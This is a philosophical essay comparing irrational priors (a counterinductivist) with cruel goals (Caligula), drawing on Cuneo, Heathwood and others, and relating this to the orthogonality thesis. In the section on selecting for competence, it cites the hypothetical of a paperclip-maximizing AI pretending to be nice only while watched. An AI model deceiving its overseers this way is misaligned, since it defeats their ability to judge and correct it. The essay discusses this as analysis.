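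Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, after a phrase of J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts. *Introduction*, by Cowie and Rowland, gives the simple example of someone who argues that there can't be moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the earth, and nobody infers that the earth has no age.

Cuneo defends his first premise by arguing that epistemic facts share the features that critics find suspicious in moral facts. For example, both kinds of fact give people reasons that don't depend on what they want, and neither fits easily into a scientific picture of the world. People who reject both kinds on these grounds must admit that they have no reason to believe their own conclusion. If Cuneo is right, Caligula could have a reason to stop hurting people even though he doesn't want to, just as the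 counterinductivist has a reason to expect the sunrise even though his prior leads him not to.

Cowie and Rowland note that the argument can also run in the other direction, since someone who is surer that there are no moral facts than that there are epistemic ones can use Cuneo's first premise to reject both. Most people are more confident that the counterinductivist is irrational than of any verdict on Caligula. This favours Cuneo's direction, but only if his premise is true.

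Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, rejects Cuneo's parallel between moral and epistemic claims, although he is a moral realist and would have welcomed Cuneo's conclusion. He argues that "it is reasonable for her to believe this" just means roughly "this is likely, given her evidence", while no plain description can replace "good" in the same way.

Heathwood's test is whether someone who rejects a definition seems confused. Suppose we are convinced that all pleasure is good in itself, and a colleague denies that malicious pleasure is. We would think she was wrong, but not that she had failed to understand the word "good". By contrast, someone who says that a man with a niece but no nephew isn't an uncle doesn't know what an uncle is. Suppose Sally sees wet streets and agrees that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but denies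 that it would be reasonable to believe it rained. He thinks she is as confused as the person who misunderstands what an uncle is.

In *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, Cosker-Rowland objects to a similar definition, on which a reason to believe something is a fact that makes it more probable. The fact that a healthy woman is in her office today makes it more probable that she will die there today, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to believe that she will. Heathwood answers that it is a very weak reason. He adds that if the definition does need correcting, his test gives the same result when applied to the corrected version.

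Heathwood seems to be right about the word "reasonable", but the counterinductivist can agree with him. After seeing a hundred black ravens, the counterinductivist thinks that the next is unlikely, given this evidence, to be black, and concludes that it would be unreasonable to believe that it will be. He disagrees with inductivists about what the evidence makes likely, but unlike Sally, he isn't confused about the word.

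In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* (2018), Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou question this notion of likelihood. If it means objective chance, the definition is wrong, because someone with every reason to think a coin is fair shouldn't be confident of ten tails in a row, even if the coin secretly has tails on both sides. If it means what an ideal thinker would expect, the definition depends on a norm for thinkers. Heathwood rejects both readings and says that evidence stands in objective relations to claims, much as premises entail a conclusion.

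Seeing a hundred black ravens doesn't entail anything about the next one, and a coherent agent can then have any credence that it will be black. Schoenfield observes that Carnap looked for principles that would fix such credences and failed. Until someone finds them, Cuneo can say that the counterinductivist violates a norm that we can't reduce to plain facts.

Christopher Cowie rejects the analogy for a different reason in *Morality and Epistemic Judgment* (2019). According to Cuneo and Case's review, *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, he thinks epistemic reasons resemble the rules of games or etiquette, which lack the authority moral reasons would need. He points out that we have strong evidence for countless trivial truths that we have no real reason to believe. Cuneo and Case reply that we have a real reason to believe something only if believing it would contribute to a state such as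 understanding or wisdom.

Michael Campbell's *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox* (2017) defends Cuneo's strategy against Cowie. Campbell compares denying that epistemic norms have this authority to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The comparison may work against someone who admits that the evidence supports a claim but disregards it. The counterinductivist doesn't admit that the evidence supports the claim, so he never says anything that sounds paradoxical.

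### Truth as the aim of belief

Cuneo's opponents can accept that there are norms for belief and give a reason why they don't extend to goals.

1. An attitude can be mistaken only if it aims to match something beyond itself.
2. Beliefs aim to match the facts, while terminal desires don't aim to match anything.
3. A prior is a set of beliefs.
4. So a prior can be mistaken, but a terminal goal can't.

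This is Hume's argument about the passions, extended to priors. Realists about value reject the second premise, and people who think that a prior measures caring reject the third. Even for those who accept both, it isn't obvious what "aim" means. Cuneo points out that wishful beliefs are still beliefs, so a belief doesn't have to come from an attempt to get at the truth. Lenman finds it more plausible that a person's attitudes count as beliefs only if a concern for truth governs most of them, but he doubts this too. If someone formed all such attitudes to suit his wishes and acted on them as other people act on their beliefs, we might still call them beliefs and think them disastrous for him.

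The counterinductivist, by contrast, wants to know whether the sun will rise and thinks his method is the best way to find out. So we can accuse him of missing the truth, but not of failing to aim at it.

A person can be rational and still have false beliefs. Schwarz observes that if priors were rational to the extent that they led to true beliefs, the ideal prior would be certain of every truth. But Wikipedia has given people more knowledge than the ancient Greeks had without making them much more rational. He suggests that a rational prior gives high probability only to things that couldn't easily have turned out otherwise. Whether a prior is rational can't depend on what the actual world is like. If the moon landings had been a hoax, conspiracy theorists would still have been irrational, even though they were right.

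It must therefore mean things that, as far as anyone could tell before getting any evidence, couldn't easily have turned out otherwise. Schwarz sees no way to judge this except by our own prior, so he concludes that a prior meets the standard to the extent that it agrees with ours. He compares this to the view that torturing kittens is wrong because we value not torturing them. He calls his position peculiar and says he would be happy to do better.

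The appeal to truth establishes a difference between priors and goals. If the sun rises, the counterinductivist's low credence that it would rise was inaccurate, whatever anyone's prior. Nothing that happens could show Caligula's goal to be inaccurate, unless there are facts about value. But Schwarz's difficulty is a reason to doubt that we can also use the aim of truth to tell which inaccurate priors are irrational.

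### Priors that defeat a person's goals

Another argument for treating priors and goals differently relies on what beliefs are for.

1. Accurate beliefs help people get almost anything they want.
2. A counterinductive prior leads to inaccurate beliefs.
3. So it tends to defeat the goals of anyone who has it.
4. A terminal goal can't be bad in this way, because a person's terminal goals are the measure of that person's success.

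Cuneo and Case report that Cowie thinks we have reason to follow epistemic norms only because of how they relate to our interests, and Hilary Kornblith defended a similar view. Lenman illustrates the idea with a book that states plain facts about how to catch fish. Intelligent cows would admire its accuracy, but intelligent seals would treat it as advice. Facts about what the evidence makes likely are like the facts in this book, and we are like the seals because we all have an interest in getting things right.

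Cuneo objects to making epistemic norms depend on goals. In Lenman's variation on one of Cuneo's examples, a man always aims to believe the worst of you. He sees you rescue some children from a fire and can't help believing that you are brave. That belief is justified, even though it frustrates his aim. This is a good objection to the claim that justification is just usefulness, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that bad priors usually keep people from achieving their goals.

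The harder question is whose prior we should use to judge this. Suppose a rope bridge has held on each of the last 98 days. Crossing it is worth 10 to the counterinductivist if it holds and −100 if it breaks, and staying at home is worth 0. By Laplace's rule, the credence that it will hold today is 99/100, so crossing has an expected utility of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. If he reverses the rule, his credence is 1/100 and crossing has an expected utility of 0.1 − 99 = −98.9. By his own calculation, adopting Laplace's prior would make him cross and leave him much worse off. If we reminded him that he stayed at home on all 98 days while his neighbours crossed safely, he would take their safe crossings as evidence that the bridge was about to break.

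We therefore assert the second premise from our own prior, and it gives the counterinductivist no reason he would recognize. The premise may still be true. If the bridge holds, he has missed something he himself wanted. Caligula's goal has no such drawback, because if his plans work, he gets exactly what he wants.

### What the orthogonality thesis needs

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, though people sometimes treat it as a claim about which goals are rational. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals effectively in varied situations.

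Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, because an agent with that goal wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

Armstrong's main argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward. Its method works for any utility function but needs an impossible amount of computing power. He therefore imagines a similar super-agent designing a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If the super-agent could succeed, the smaller agent is possible. Anyone who denies this for some goal must claim that even a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build an effective agent with that goal would fail.

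The argument doesn't work if we replace the goal with the prior. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI pull the wrong lever forever, so its method does not succeed with every prior. In another of Armstrong's examples, people with a gun to their heads would work hard at almost any task, and the gun wouldn't make them less intelligent. He infers that an artificial agent could have such a task as its terminal goal. But if the gunman could force people to expect every regularity to reverse, they would become worse at almost everything, including the task the gunman set.

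None of this depends on whether Caligula is rational. Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis a descriptive claim and denies that it implies moral relativism. A machine that makes paperclips has to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, but it doesn't have to consider whether paperclips are worth making. Its success would therefore be no evidence about whether some other goal is better justified. As Yudkowsky says, defining "intelligent" to exclude such a machine wouldn't make it less capable.

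So even if Cuneo is right that everyone has a reason not to be cruel, Bostrom and Armstrong could still be right that a very capable agent might ignore it. The thesis would be in doubt only if understanding such reasons were enough to make any capable agent act on them, or if ignoring them made an agent less capable. Neither follows from the claim that the counterinductivist is irrational.

### Selecting for competence

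Priors and goals also differ in how they respond to selection. Suppose a weather service tests 4,000 applicants by asking each for ten forecasts, and passes those who get at least eight right. The weather follows past patterns 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Half the applicants expect past patterns to continue and half expect them to reverse. Each half has 1,000 kind people and 1,000 cruel people. They all want the job because the salary would help them get whatever else they want.

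| Prior | Goal | Applicants | Chance of passing | Expected number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Kind | 1,000 | 0.93 | 930 |
| Inductive | Cruel | 1,000 | 0.93 | 930 |
| Counterinductive | Kind | 1,000 | 0.0000004 | almost 0 |
| Counterinductive | Cruel | 1,000 | 0.0000004 | almost 0 |

The test removes virtually all the counterinductivists but leaves the ratio of kind to cruel people unchanged, because selection changes the ratio between two groups only if they have different chances of passing. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, with the chance of passing in place of the likelihood.

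Selection can affect goals as well. Someone whose terminal goal was to fail tests would not get the job, and neither would someone who spent all his time counting sand and never applied. The weather service could also watch how applicants treat people, but a cruel applicant who knew this could be polite until it stopped watching. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a paperclip maximizer, which could do scientific research or pretend to be nice for as long as this led to more paperclips. A counterinductivist could pretend to be an inductive forecaster only if he could work out what one would predict. If he does this consistently and acts on the results, it is hard to say that he is still counterinductive about the weather.

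Selection for competence also doesn't identify the rational prior, because it favours whatever prior works on the test. If the test used an urn of five red and five black balls, drawn without replacement, people who expected a change of colour would do better than people who expected the same colour again.

The contrast disappears for errors that the test doesn't cover. Suppose some applicants forecast like other inductive forecasters, except that they are certain the sun won't rise on 1 June 2040. If the test takes place before then, they have the same 93% chance of passing. Until that date, selecting for competence removes this belief no more than it removes cruelty. When the sun rises that day, they will all be wrong, however accurate their earlier forecasts were.

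Other errors may never be tested, such as errors about places too distant for anyone to observe, or about what would happen if people did something they will never dare to do. Cuneo and Case imagine people who don't need rational beliefs to satisfy their desires because technology looks after them, like the passengers on the spaceship in the film *Wall-E*. They think such people would still have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition. The instrumental argument can't account for that reason, because superstition wouldn't keep the passengers from getting anything they want.

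Beliefs and goals may differ even when a false belief does no harm. Suppose one passenger on a ship believes that a god built it and another believes that engineers did. They can't both be right, although neither will ever be worse off for being wrong. But if one of them lives for chess and the other for swimming, neither may be making a mistake.
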